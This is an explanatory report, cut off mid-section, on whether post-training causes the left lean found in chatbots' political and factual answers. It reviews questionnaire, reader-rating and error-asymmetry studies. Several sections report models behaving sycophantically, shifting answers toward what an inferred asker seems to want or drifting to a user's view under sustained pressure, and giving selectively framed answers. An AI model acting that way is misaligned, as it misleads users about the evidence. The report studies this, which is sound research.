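# Does post-training explain the left lean in language models' factual answers?

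## What is the claim, and how is a chatbot trained?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok run on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict which word is likely to come next. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, researchers have given these systems political tests, and the scores have mostly been left of centre. In *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) ran eleven such tests ten times each on 24 chatbots from a wide range of companies. Most of the tests placed most of the chatbots on the left, but one, the Nolan Test, placed them in the middle.

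"Left lean" here means only that a model's answers tend to match left-of-centre positions, whatever the cause. It doesn't imply that the answers are wrong, since a correct answer can match one party's position.

A popular explanation is that models lean left because of what companies do to them after they have learned from text, not because of the text itself. Mowshowitz (2024) argued in *How Chatbots became Political*, a widely read opinion piece for the New York Times, that most models are near the political centre after the first phase of training and that the typical model shifts left in the second. The US government has added a motive to this explanation. Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), which President Trump signed in July 2025, refers to "ideological biases or social agendas" that people build into models. It forbids federal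 agencies to buy models whose developers intentionally encode partisan judgements without the user's knowledge or request.

The account is somewhat odd, because it requires many rival companies to have tuned countless answers the same way. But it is clearly right in part, since these companies do train some value judgements into their models, such as refusing to give out bioweapon recipes. To see what would have to be true for the account to hold, we can follow one question through training: does raising the minimum wage reduce employment?

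### The training stages

Pre-training comes first and uses by far the most text. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a useful example because its makers published everything, including the data. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that pre-training used up to 5.9 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Two shorter stages followed, the first on 100 billion tokens of selected material and the second on long documents. For the larger model, these three stages took about 47 days, and everything after them took about nine.

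The result is a base model, which continues documents rather than really answering questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert gave the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It correctly produced George W. Bush, then moved on to the governor of Florida, a gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a fully trained chatbot, also named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

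A base model continues a political prompt in the voice of someone who might have written it. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) gave a smaller Llama base model the words "Medicare for All would", and it continued with "be a disaster for the American people". Given a sentence about federal diversity programmes, the same model called them a good idea and the law. So a base model asked about the minimum wage might answer as a restaurant lobby would or as a trade union would, depending on whose documents the prompt resembles. Pre-training determines which claims about wages and jobs the model has seen, how often, and alongside what other text.

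Post-training turns this into an assistant, usually in several steps.

- **Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)** continues the next-word training, but on example questions paired with the answers the developer wants. For the minimum wage, the examples could teach a model to give a verdict, to set out studies on both sides, or to decline. They could also teach a particular verdict, if enough of them contained one.
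- **Preference training** works on comparisons. Suppose a model drafts two answers, both accurate, one opening with jobs lost and the other with families lifted out of poverty. A rater picks the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model, the reward model, learns from many such picks to score any answer at all, and those scores then steer the chatbot. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains on the pairs themselves.
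- **Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards** pays out only when a program can check the result: the code runs, the sum is right. No answer key exists for the minimum wage, so this step can touch the answer only indirectly.

Preference training is the stage where a lean is most likely to spread. Raters' tastes in tone and emphasis on other subjects can carry over to a question about wages, even if no rater saw that question and nobody wrote about the subject. Lambert notes that RLHF generalises across subjects far better than SFT does.

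In what Lambert calls the elicitation view, post-training mostly draws out what the base model already contains. If post-training did only that, a left lean in the chatbot would have to exist in the base model in some form. Lambert thinks the view is likely to hold only for lighter post-training, and post-training is getting heavier. Only about 5% of the computing used to train DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, went to post-training, but the share has been rising since.

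The boundary between the stages is also blurry. The Olmo team mixed instruction examples into the later part of base training. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) points out that Alibaba used its earlier chat models to filter the pre-training text for Qwen2.5 and to write some of it. Such a "base" model has already been exposed to some of a chatbot's habits. After training, a company can also add standing instructions (a system prompt), which can tilt answers without any further training.

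### Factual questions and value questions

Whether humans are warming the planet is a factual question because evidence can settle it. Evidence has settled it, though partisans still dispute the answer. Whether to tax carbon is a value question. Two people could agree on the amount of warming and the costs but still disagree about the tax because one gives more weight to people not yet born.

Whether raising the minimum wage reduces employment is a less clear case. It is strictly a factual question, but the effect depends on the size of the increase and on how high local wages already were, and economists have argued over the evidence for decades. Anyone writing a short answer has to decide which studies to put first, whether a very small loss counts as "reducing employment", and whether to mention the workers who keep their jobs and earn more. Values affect those decisions, so in practice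 this is a mixed question.

A factual answer can lean because it is wrong, or because it is lopsided as a whole even though every sentence is right. The second is a recognised problem in the industry. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* describes a test of about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Where the company's models showed bias, it mostly took the form of stating personal opinions, covering one side more fully than the other, or matching and escalating a user's heated language.

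The executive order makes the same distinction between facts and values. It requires "truth-seeking" when a user wants factual information, and it also requires "ideological neutrality". A model can probably meet both requirements when it answers questions about the minimum wage. But if neutrality means taking a position halfway between the parties, a model can't meet both on the causes of warming, because the evidence doesn't support the halfway position.

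Many of the quiz items behind chatbots' reputation for leaning left are about values rather than facts. *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?*, a 2023 critique of one such test, quotes the item "The freer the market, the freer the people." A chatbot's disagreement with that statement doesn't show how it would answer a factual question about employment figures.

### Four candidate explanations

**Deliberate tuning** is the simplest explanation. Someone at the company wants left-leaning answers and trains the model to give them. Companies can have political aims for a model, though the best-known case, Grok from Elon Musk's xAI, points away from the left. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports on about 148,000 texts that six models wrote on 107 Swedish political issues. Five of the models mostly stayed near the middle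 of Swedish politics. Grok differed from the others on migration, crime and gender, and the researchers connected this with Musk's stated wish for a model closer to his own outlook.

The lean could also be **an unintended side effect of tuning**. Companies hire people to rate answers as good or bad, and Stanford HAI's *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models* lists that feedback among the possible sources of bias. Raters could introduce a lean without meaning to. Mowshowitz argues that companies reward answers that seem broadly inoffensive, that mildly left-leaning answers feel "normal" to the raters, and that preferences learned on a few topics then spread to others. Rozado suggests that because many developers trained their models on text written by ChatGPT, those models may have picked up its political lean along with its style.

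Tuning produces some traits that developers don't want, such as a readiness to change an answer because the prompt hints at a different one. In the sycophancy study, four of the five base models switched answers about 0.2–4% as often as their tuned versions. This shows that post-training can create a broad habit nobody intended, but not that it created a political lean in the same way.

The **inheritance** explanation is that the lean comes from the pre-training text. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled the training data of several open models and used a language model to classify the documents. In the main pre-training set for Olmo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, 4.2% of documents leaned left and 1.5% leaned right. Nearly all the rest had little or no political content. The left- and right-leaning documents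 also wrote about the same subject differently. On climate, right-leaning documents emphasized economic stability, national sovereignty and the dangers of rapid regulation, while left-leaning ones emphasized urgency and scientific authority. A model could learn that difference in emphasis without any feedback from raters.

But the SFT examples for Olmo 2 were more lopsided still, 1.5% left against 0.12% right. Counting documents does not acquit post-training.

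The last candidate is **accuracy**. On some disputed factual questions, such as whether humans are causing global warming, people associate the better-supported answer with the left, so a model that answers correctly will look left-leaning. An accurate model should also give well-supported answers that people associate with the right, such as most economists' view that rent control reduces the supply of rental housing. Studies of reward models offer some ambiguous support for this idea. According to MIT News' *Some language reward models exhibit political bias*, several reward models trained on human preferences scored left-leaning statements above right-leaning ones. Communications of the ACM adds that reward models trained on supposedly objective facts did the same. This may be because the facts lean left, because the collections of facts do, or because the models already associated truth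 with the left before they were tuned.

More than one of these explanations could be true. The training text might lean slightly left, raters might increase that lean, and part of what remains might be correct answers. A lean inherited from the text is especially hard to separate from accuracy. Ceron and colleagues found that left-leaning documents came more often from established newspapers, and right-leaning ones more often from blogs. A developer who filters for reliable sources would then make the model more accurate and also increase the share of left-leaning text in its training data.

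Still, the four make different predictions, at least in their pure forms.

| Explanation | Base models | Differences between companies | Topics nobody trained on | Direction of factual errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate tuning | No lean | Large, following each company's aims | Little lean, unless the tuning spreads | Left |
| Side effect of tuning | No lean, or a weaker one | Small where raters, rules and borrowed data are alike | Lean spreads to them | Left, where raters' tastes outweigh accuracy |
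| Inheritance from text | Lean already present, perhaps hidden | Small, since most use similar web text | Lean wherever the text leans | Whichever way the text errs, probably left |
| Accuracy | Lean on the same facts, as far as the model knows them | Small among the most accurate models | Lean only where the evidence does | Neither way |

The last column is the most useful for separating accuracy from the other explanations. If a model's mistakes on disputed facts lean left and right equally often, accuracy is enough to explain its left-coded correct answers. If most of the mistakes lean left, something besides accuracy must be contributing. The first column is harder to use for separating the remaining explanations, because base models answer quizzes so badly. In Rozado's tests, 42% of their responses were unusable, compared with 11% for the chatbots, and random answers to these tests also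 score near the centre.

### What it takes to explain a lean

The claim that post-training explains the lean means both that tuning can produce such a lean and that it did so in these models.

Tuning can move a model's politics. Rozado trained a version of GPT-3.5 on about 32,000 snippets of conservative writing and model-written conservative answers, and its test scores moved right. A version trained on left-wing material moved left. Mowshowitz puts the total training cost at about $2,000. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) calls the biases of instruction tuning "easily explainable and controllable", on the ground that fine-tuning a model is trivial. Rozado's experiment supports the claim that they are controllable, but it doesn't show what any company actually did. A company could have used tuning to push a model left, push it right, or pull a left-leaning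 base model back to the centre.

Testing whether post-training causes the lean requires comparing the same model before and after it. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, did this with seven pairs of models, asking which of two countries had behaved more justifiably in an invented dispute. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 showed no significant preference for or against China as a base model, but after post-training it favoured China at average odds of roughly 18 to 1. This is the right kind of evidence, and the change is very large, but it concerns loyalty to countries and is of little use for judging left or right lean. Bladon and Bent also concede that their base models might hold preferences that the test failed to bring out.

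Suppose a base model's true lean is 3 points left of centre on some scale, but garbled answers hide most of it and the model scores 1. If the chatbot built from it scores 4, post-training will seem to have added 3 points, when it added 1 and made the other 2 visible. In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, Rozado (2025) acknowledges that the tuning in his own results may have been neutral, and that the apparent increase may come from the difficulty of measuring base models.

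A better experiment would keep the base model and swap the tuning data. If the lean changed with the data, tuning would be the cause; otherwise, the cause would be something before tuning. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) reports such a swap for cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement. The models overwhelmingly kept their pre-training biases, whichever instruction data they received. Political lean may behave differently, and Qwen's turn towards China suggests that some political preferences do.

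Even a clear result of this kind would not show intent, since deliberate and careless training choices can change a model in the same way. To judge intent, one would want the instructions that companies gave their raters and the reasons behind them, but outsiders rarely see either. The US government can seek some information about training. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), the White House budget office's guidance on the executive order, lets a federal agency ask a vendor which steps in pre-training and post-training affected the factuality of its model's answers.

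## How consistent is the left lean, and how much of it comes from the test?

To explain the lean, researchers need to know how large it is, how many models share it, and whether it persists when the questions are asked differently. They have mostly measured it by giving chatbots political questionnaires, asking people to rate chatbots' open-ended answers, or scoring longer texts that chatbots write.

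### Political questionnaires

A questionnaire such as the Political Compass Test presents statements, offers four answers to each, from strong disagreement to strong agreement, and converts the answers into a position on a map. Rozado ran the 2024 survey of 24 chatbots this way between December 2023 and January 2024. It covered GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, early versions of Claude, Gemini and Grok, and open models such as Llama 2. Newer models have replaced these, so the scores are out of date, but the method still has the same problems.

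On the Political Compass, where scores run to 10 in each direction, the chatbots averaged 3.7 points left of centre on economics and 4.2 on social questions. A chatbot's score typically varied by only about 7% between repeats of the same test, so random variation doesn't explain the lean.

Chatbots often refuse to answer such questions, so Rozado wrapped each one in wording that pushed the model towards one of the permitted answers, and tried up to ten times to get one. About a third of GPT-4's replies were still unusable, mostly statements that it had no political preferences. Its score is therefore based on answers given under pressure and leaves out the refusals that an ordinary user would also have seen. This may matter less than it seems, because when Rozado dropped the final push and changed some other settings, unusable replies rose from 11% to 20% on average but the scores hardly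 changed.

A bigger problem is deciding where the political centre is. The same models scored as centrist on the Nolan Test and left-leaning on the other tests, so the difference must come from the questions and from where each test's designers put the centre. Rozado later wrote that such tests inevitably have their own calibration biases.

Newer models still mostly score on the left. Antipov (2026), in *Левые, либертарианцы, противники евгеники* ("Leftists, libertarians, opponents of eugenics"), describes a test given dozens of times to 16 leading models. Fifteen of them kept scoring in the same area, which the headline calls left and libertarian, and reordering and rewording the questions made little difference. Researchers at the Brookings think tank gave quizzes to seven chatbots and found that only Grok had changed much as Washington's politics shifted.

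### Asking readers

Few people use a chatbot by asking it to agree or disagree with statements. The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall instead asked 24 models from eight companies 30 political questions and had Americans judge the open-ended answers. The Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that 10,007 people compared anonymized answers head to head, making 180,126 judgements. Readers saw OpenAI's o3, then about a month old, as left-leaning on most topics, according to Entrepreneur's *These Are the Most (and Least) Biased AI Models*.

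On 18 of the 30 questions, readers saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, adds that Republicans saw a left slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in the models of seven. The Democrats' ratings are more persuasive evidence because conservatives' sensitivity to left-leaning bias can't explain them.

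One question was whether the US should keep the death penalty. An Alibaba model answered that abolition "promotes fairness and shows that human life is always valuable", and left out deterrence and victims' families. Readers rated this answer left-leaning. A Google model gave strong arguments on both sides and said there was no consensus, and readers rated its answer neutral.

Readers saw about four times as much slant in OpenAI's models as in Google's. On average, they couldn't distinguish Google's and DeepSeek's models from neutral, and they rated xAI's second for left slant. The team repeated the exercise with models released by late summer 2025. In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall reports that Gemini was the only major model without a noticeable left lean, and that Democrats now saw a left lean in three of the five main models.

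These ratings measure the slant Americans perceive, and Hall accepts that an answer can seem neutral and still be factually wrong. The team chose contentious questions with no clear right answer. That makes it unlikely that readers were mistaking correct facts for slant, but it also means the study provides little evidence about factual questions. A short instruction to be neutral was enough to make the answers seem less slanted, particularly to Republicans.

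### The Washington Post's 30 words

In June 2026 the Washington Post put political questions to six newer models and sorted the answers by whether they gave left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 70% and Claude Opus 4.8 in 43%. Even Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab says it built on conservative principles, gave only left-leaning arguments in 50%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave arguments from both sides in 93%.

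But the Post had told the models to write no more than 30 words, at a ninth-grade reading level. It is hard to state even one argument about health insurance, let alone two, in 30 words. A critic of the test reran it on two of the models and removed the restrictions step by step.

| Conditions in the rerun | GPT-5.5: only left-leaning arguments | Claude Opus 4.8: only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|---|
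| The Post's instructions | 80% | 38% |
| Without the word limit | 62% | 17% |
| Without any of the instructions | 34% | 9% |
| Also without fringe questions | 16% | 0% |

For the last row, the critic kept only questions where at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. One of the Post's questions was whether the US should use its military to conquer new territory for resources. Most Republicans would say no, so a model that argues only against conquest isn't taking the left's side. Gemini was the only model that offered the Post an argument for conquest, so some of its balance came from treating even that question as one with two sides.

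An answer can present both sides and still lean towards one, so the critic also had AI models judge the overall leaning of the answers in the last row, taking into account emphasis, hedges and conclusions. By that measure, 67% of GPT-5.5's answers were at least somewhat left of centre, though only about 11% were solidly left. For Claude Opus 4.8, 16% were centre-left and none were further left. So the Post's instructions greatly exaggerated how one-sided the answers were, but they didn't create GPT-5.5's lean. Claude's answers showed little lean once the restrictions were removed.

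### Pressing for an answer

The word limit made balance difficult, and a forced-choice test, which makes the model pick from fixed options, rules it out. The most extreme recent example is a test by the research studio Convovo, which Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) describes from a TechCrunch report. Convovo asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 races in the 2026 US midterm elections and told them to name one candidate without hedging. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol picked the Democrat in 97% of its answers, including 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, while Grok 4.7 picked the Republican in 92%.

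These percentages mostly measure the direction of a model's lean rather than its strength. A model that very slightly prefers the Democrat in every race may name the Democrat every time if it must name someone, which would give it the same score as a committed partisan. The models also searched the web before answering. Grok's results included the site of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23% of answers, so some of the gap may come from search rather than training. OpenAI objected that Convovo had used a developer interface and that the results don't reflect what people see in ChatGPT.

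In *PoliticsBench*, Khetan and Khetan (2026) applied pressure through role-play instead. They wrote 20 four-stage stories. In one, a city installs AI cameras to stop muggings, a privacy group asks the character to sue, crime falls, and the police then flag the character by mistake. At each stage, the model had to say what it thought and what it would do. Three AI judges scored the replies for ten traits, such as egalitarianism and respect for tradition, and the researchers combined the trait scores into a single score from −100 (right) to +100 (left).

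Seven of the eight models came out on the left: GPT-5.4 mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, DeepSeek V3.2, a Llama model and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3. The eighth, Grok 4.1, came out on the right, but it isn't clear by how much. Its score is −22.7 in one sentence of the paper, −7.8 in the next and −17.8 in a table of traits. The −7.8 is not significantly different from zero, because Grok's scores varied enormously from story to story. These numbers support little more than the conclusion that Grok is probably somewhat to the right of the other models, and erratic.

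The scale also scores a balanced answer as left-leaning. When Khetan and Khetan gave the judges a deliberately balanced answer as a check, it scored +15.5. One likely reason is that the scale counts "nuanced pragmatism" as a left-leaning trait and "moral certainty" as a right-leaning one, so a careful answer scores further left. The seven left-leaning models averaged between about +25 and +39. Measured from the balanced answer, they would still lean left, but by a much smaller 9 to 23 points or so.

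### Who seems to be asking

A questionnaire may also contain a hint about who is asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, April 2026) tested this on GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1. The researchers used the Political Compass and a Pew Research Center quiz, along with 1,540 questions from Pew's opinion surveys, for which they knew how Democrats and Republicans had answered.

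With nothing added, all six models leaned left on all three instruments. The models' answers were closer to the Democrats' on 75–82% of the 293 survey questions that divided the parties most.

Törnberg and Schimmel added one sentence before each question: "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." On a set of 500 partisan questions, the share of answers closer to the Democrats' position fell from 70–77% to between 14% and 43%, depending on the model. When the asker was introduced as a progressive Democrat instead, the share rose only to 85–93%.

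Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that the effect is lopsided because the models already treat an anonymous asker as someone who wants left-leaning answers. When they asked the models to describe the likely asker, 94% of the replies mentioned a researcher, a pollster or an academic. When they asked which answer that person wanted to hear, the models named the Democrats' preferred option 75% of the time. On this account, part of the lean is sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they seem to want to hear.

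The second of those findings is hard to interpret. A model that leaned left for a different reason might also guess that a stranger wants the left-leaning answer, much as people tend to assume others agree with them. The models may also treat "as a conservative Republican" partly as a request for a conservative answer, and Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this almost certainly contributes.

They also ran a smaller check on the 30 most partisan questions, introducing the asker as an ordinary American answering a survey, a student doing homework or a retiree. The ordinary American introduction moved the answers right by 0.035 on their measure of distance, compared with 0.47 for the conservative Republican. If the lean came mainly from tailoring answers to imagined academics, that introduction should have removed much of it. The retiree had about the same small effect and the student had almost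 none. Törnberg and Schimmel call the lean real under the usual prompts. They object to treating it as a fixed property of the model, and the evidence for that objection is strong, since one sentence about the user was enough to reverse the lean.

They also found a flaw in the Political Compass, but it biases scores in the opposite direction. By their count, 36 of its statements lean right and only 20 lean left, so a model that tends to agree with statements would score further right. All six models still scored on the left.

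### A test from Sweden

Nearly all of this evidence measures models against American politics. *IssueBench* (2025), by Röttger and colleagues, does too, but it uses writing tasks. The researchers collected the kinds of requests real users make, such as for essays or speeches, combined them with political issues, and scored which side each model's response took. On the 20 issues they could match to party positions, every model leaned towards the Democrats, though the researchers say it is unclear whether those issues are typical of US politics.

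In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) adapted the method for the Swedish election of September 2026. This is the full study behind Chalmers University of Technology's announcement that five of six chatbots stayed near the middle. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mistral Large 2512, Grok 4.3 and the version of GPT then behind ChatGPT. Each wrote about every proposal in 77 formats, with neutral, favourable and unfavourable versions of every request. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged which side each text took. The researchers planned a human check of a sample of its judgements but had not finished it.

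The centre-left Social Democrats were the nearest party to all six models, but by small margins. On a scale where full agreement and full disagreement are four points apart, Claude's average distance was 1.48 points from the Social Democrats, 1.60 from the centre-right Moderates, and 1.72 from both the Left Party and the nationalist Sweden Democrats. None of the differences between parties was statistically significant for any model after correction for the number of comparisons.

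"No party favoured" is a fair summary of these numbers, but the study's design makes that result likely. The researchers recorded every party as agreeing or disagreeing with every proposal, so a perfectly balanced text is at least one point away from all of them. GPT wrote mostly balanced texts on 77 of the 107 proposals. The other models often argued for whatever was proposed, and some of the "neutral" requests encouraged this, such as one for an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro. A model that argues for proposals from both sides will end up in the middle whatever its own lean. Excluding Grok, the models' average text supported both a third legal gender (+0.83) and repealing the Gender Recognition Act (+0.79).

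The method could still detect large differences between models. Grok scored +1.22 on whether health and education staff should have to report undocumented migrants, while the others averaged −0.03. Grok's answers were also more favourable than the others' to deporting dual citizens, banning burqas in public and imprisoning children. If one of the other models had leaned as sharply to the left on a whole group of issues, the study would probably have shown it.

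The Swedish result limits how consistent we can call the left lean. Bruinsma and colleagues point out that Sweden is generally to the left of the US on taxes and welfare, so a text that sounds like a Democrat's in the US may sound moderate in Sweden. But geography may not fully explain the result. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) reports that when researchers in neighbouring Denmark gave several chatbots a candidate test from the 2022 election, all of them came out at the centre or to the left of it. The Danish team used a questionnaire and the Swedish team used writing tasks, and that difference may matter as much as the country.

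### The trouble with rankings

Grok is the usual exception to the left lean, but different testers place it differently. The table also includes a test by the company Vetto, which scored neutrality in conversations of 26 to 30 messages with a simulated user who pressured the model.

| Test | Version of Grok | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hall and colleagues' reader ratings | Current in late summer 2025 | Most left-leaning of the major models |
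| *PoliticsBench* | 4.1 | Right of centre, perhaps not significantly |
| Washington Post | 4.3 | Only left-leaning arguments in 40% of answers, but more right-leaning answers than any other model |
| Bruinsma and colleagues | 4.3 | Equally close to the Social Democrats and the Moderates |
| Vetto | 4.3 | Most neutral of five models |
| Convovo | 4.7 | Picked the Republican in 92% of answers |

Some of this could be real change, because xAI has released several versions of Grok. But the middle three tests all used Grok 4.3. Gemini 3.1 Pro is an even clearer example of results depending on the test. It was the most balanced model in the Post's short answers but the least neutral in Vetto's long conversations. Vetto found that the models' main failing was drifting towards the user's view under sustained pressure, which a single short answer can't reveal.

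Anthropic tests for political bias by making the same request from opposing political sides and checking whether the model treats the two differently. According to Fortune (2025), the scores for even-handedness were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. A model could score well by helping both sides equally and still lean left when the request doesn't mention a side. Hall objects to Anthropic and OpenAI using their own models as judges, and reports that AI judges often disagree with ordinary Americans about what is slanted.

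### What survives

Findings about the direction of the lean have held up better than findings about its size. By American standards, and with no information about the user, most models from most companies still give answers somewhat left of centre. They also do so when a questionnaire's statements are slanted toward the right, and when the person asking is an ordinary American. Readers who vote Democratic notice the lean too. GPT-5.5 still leaned left when there was no limit on the length of its answers.

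The dramatic percentages have proved unreliable. For GPT-5.5, the share of one-sided answers fell from 80% to 16% after changes unrelated to the model. The tests are also too inconsistent to rank the mainstream companies. Any explanation therefore has to account for a mild lean that most companies' models share, that Grok sometimes lacks, and that a sentence about the user can reverse.

The left lean has also been found mainly on value questions, because researchers have mostly asked those. One story in *PoliticsBench* is about raising the minimum wage to $25. GPT-5.4 mini supported the increase, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 4.1 opposed it, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was mixed but inclined to oppose it. These positions don't show how the same models would answer if asked how many jobs the increase would eliminate.

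## Do answers to factual questions lean left?

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) argue in *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* that earlier work on political bias shows which positions models seem to endorse, but not whether a political lean distorts their answers to questions that have a right answer.

The complaint is fair. James Agresti, president of the American research institute Just Facts, believes that chatbots spread left-wing falsehoods. But in *Artificial Ignorance*, published by Issues & Insights, he lists seven studies that found a left lean and concedes that none of them necessarily shows that chatbots spread such falsehoods.

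### Three ways a factual answer can lean

Suppose a user asks whether a minimum-wage increase caused job losses, and good studies disagree. An answer could lean left by being wrong, for instance by saying that a study found no losses when it found some. It could also be accurate but selective, describing the studies that found no losses and omitting equally good ones that found some. Or it could include both but with unequal confidence, using "research shows" for the studies that found no losses and "some critics claim" for those that found some.

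A fact-checker can catch an error in a single answer, but selection and uneven confidence are harder to catch. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a speech that "was received well" but "included several controversial claims". Swapping the two halves of the sentence changes the impression without changing any fact. The paper lists 38 such techniques, including illustrating one side with its most embarrassing members. Any one use may be defensible, so the bias appears only when someone compares many answers.

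In all three cases, the lean is a gap between the answer and the evidence. A correct answer that suits one party is therefore not an error, and a model that states it firmly is not overconfident. Two claims deserve equal treatment only if the evidence for them is equally strong.

### Counting errors by direction

Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that the company Forum AI found at least one factual mistake in nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections. This figure can't show a political lean, because the mistakes might favour both sides equally.

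A better measure is error asymmetry. This is the error rate on questions that tempt a model towards left-wing falsehoods ("left-wing traps") minus the error rate on questions that tempt it towards right-wing ones. For example, if a model got 10 of 50 left-wing traps wrong (20%) and 5 of 50 right-wing traps wrong (10%), its error asymmetry would be +10 percentage points, a lean to the left. A model that got 20% of both wrong would be less accurate, but its score would be zero because it wouldn't lean either way.

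The result depends heavily on which questions the tester picks. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model rejects every famous falsehood and accepts 30% of obscure ones, whichever side they come from, so it has no lean. If the left-wing traps are 40 obscure falsehoods and 10 famous ones, and the right-wing traps are 10 obscure and 40 famous, the model will get 12 of the 50 left-wing traps wrong (24%) and 3 of the 50 right-wing traps wrong (6%). Its error asymmetry will be +18 points.

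The choice of questions can also hide a lean. Suppose a second model accepts 40% of obscure left-wing falsehoods but only 20% of obscure right-wing ones. If the test includes 20 obscure left-wing falsehoods and 40 obscure right-wing ones, the model will make 8 mistakes on each side and score zero.

Even an honest tester who has spent years correcting one side's claims will probably know more of that side's subtle falsehoods, and so include more of them in the questions.

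### The Just Facts test

In August 2026, Just Facts asked four chatbots 100 multiple-choice questions, using the paid versions of ChatGPT (running GPT-5.5), Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.3 and Claude Opus 4.7. It wrote the questions and answer key itself, and took many of the questions from material it had already published online. It aimed for questions that were neither trivial nor obscure, and worded so precisely that no informed person could honestly dispute the answer.

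Each question tested a false claim made by one political side. One was whether government funding per college student had risen or fallen since 2000, after inflation. It had risen by 31%, but Elizabeth Warren and Bernie Sanders had said it fell, because they left out federal money. Another was whether the US spends more per school pupil than any other country, as President Trump had said. In 2020 it ranked fifth of 36 developed countries.

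Just Facts sensibly fixed its analysis plan beforehand, after comments from three people with PhDs, and used new accounts so that the chatbots couldn't adapt to a known user. Issues & Insights reports each chatbot's share of correct answers, from which the error asymmetry can be calculated.

| Chatbot | Correct on right-wing traps | Correct on left-wing traps | Error asymmetry (percentage points) |
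|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 94% | 75% | +19 |
| Gemini | 91% | 76% | +15 |
| Claude | 91% | 81% | +10 |
| Grok | 73% | 84% | −11 |

Only ChatGPT's gap was statistically significant. The percentages and the total of 74 wrong answers imply that 67 of the questions were left-wing traps and 33 were right-wing ones. ChatGPT therefore got 17 of the left-wing traps and 2 of the right-wing ones wrong. One more mistake on the right-wing traps would have made its gap non-significant by a standard test for comparing two proportions.

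The three chatbots with positive scores also answered the same questions, so their scores are not independent findings. If Just Facts happened to pick harder left-wing falsehoods than right-wing ones, all three would appear to lean left. But Grok did better on the left-wing falsehoods than on the right-wing ones, so the left-wing ones can't have been harder for every model. The 30-point difference between Grok and ChatGPT is probably better evidence than either score alone, because the choice of questions can't easily explain it.

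The score also depends on the answer key, and Agresti's view of what counts as a falsehood is sometimes contestable. One question was whether total deaths in the main trials of the Pfizer and Moderna Covid vaccines were higher among people who got the vaccine or the placebo. The key's answer is "about the same", because the difference was not statistically significant. Claude answered "vaccine", which Agresti classes as a right-wing falsehood. In a later exchange, which didn't affect the score, Claude added that overwhelming real-world evidence had since reversed the finding. Agresti classes that as a left-wing falsehood, because randomized trials are more reliable than such evidence. But informed people can disagree about how to weigh trials against much larger observational studies.

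The precise wording probably helped the chatbots answer correctly. All four correctly answered that less than 1% of households with children have a child who goes hungry because of poverty on an average day, a fact that suits the right. If someone asked how bad child hunger is in America, the model would have to choose a statistic, and its choice could favor one side even if the statistic was accurate.

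### Economic findings with known results

Lee and colleagues ran a much larger test, using 10,490 findings from leading economics and finance journals, each about the effect of one thing on another in a particular setting. Without seeing the results, four language models predicted what a supporter of government intervention and a supporter of free markets would each expect. The two expectations differed for 1,056 of the findings. On the minimum wage, for example, a supporter of free markets would expect less hiring, while a supporter of intervention would expect employment to hold up. Two economics professors reviewed a sample of these predictions and accepted at least 93%.

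In 878 of the disputed cases, the published result matched one side's expectation. The researchers described the setting of each study to 20 models and asked them whether the effect was positive, negative, absent or mixed.

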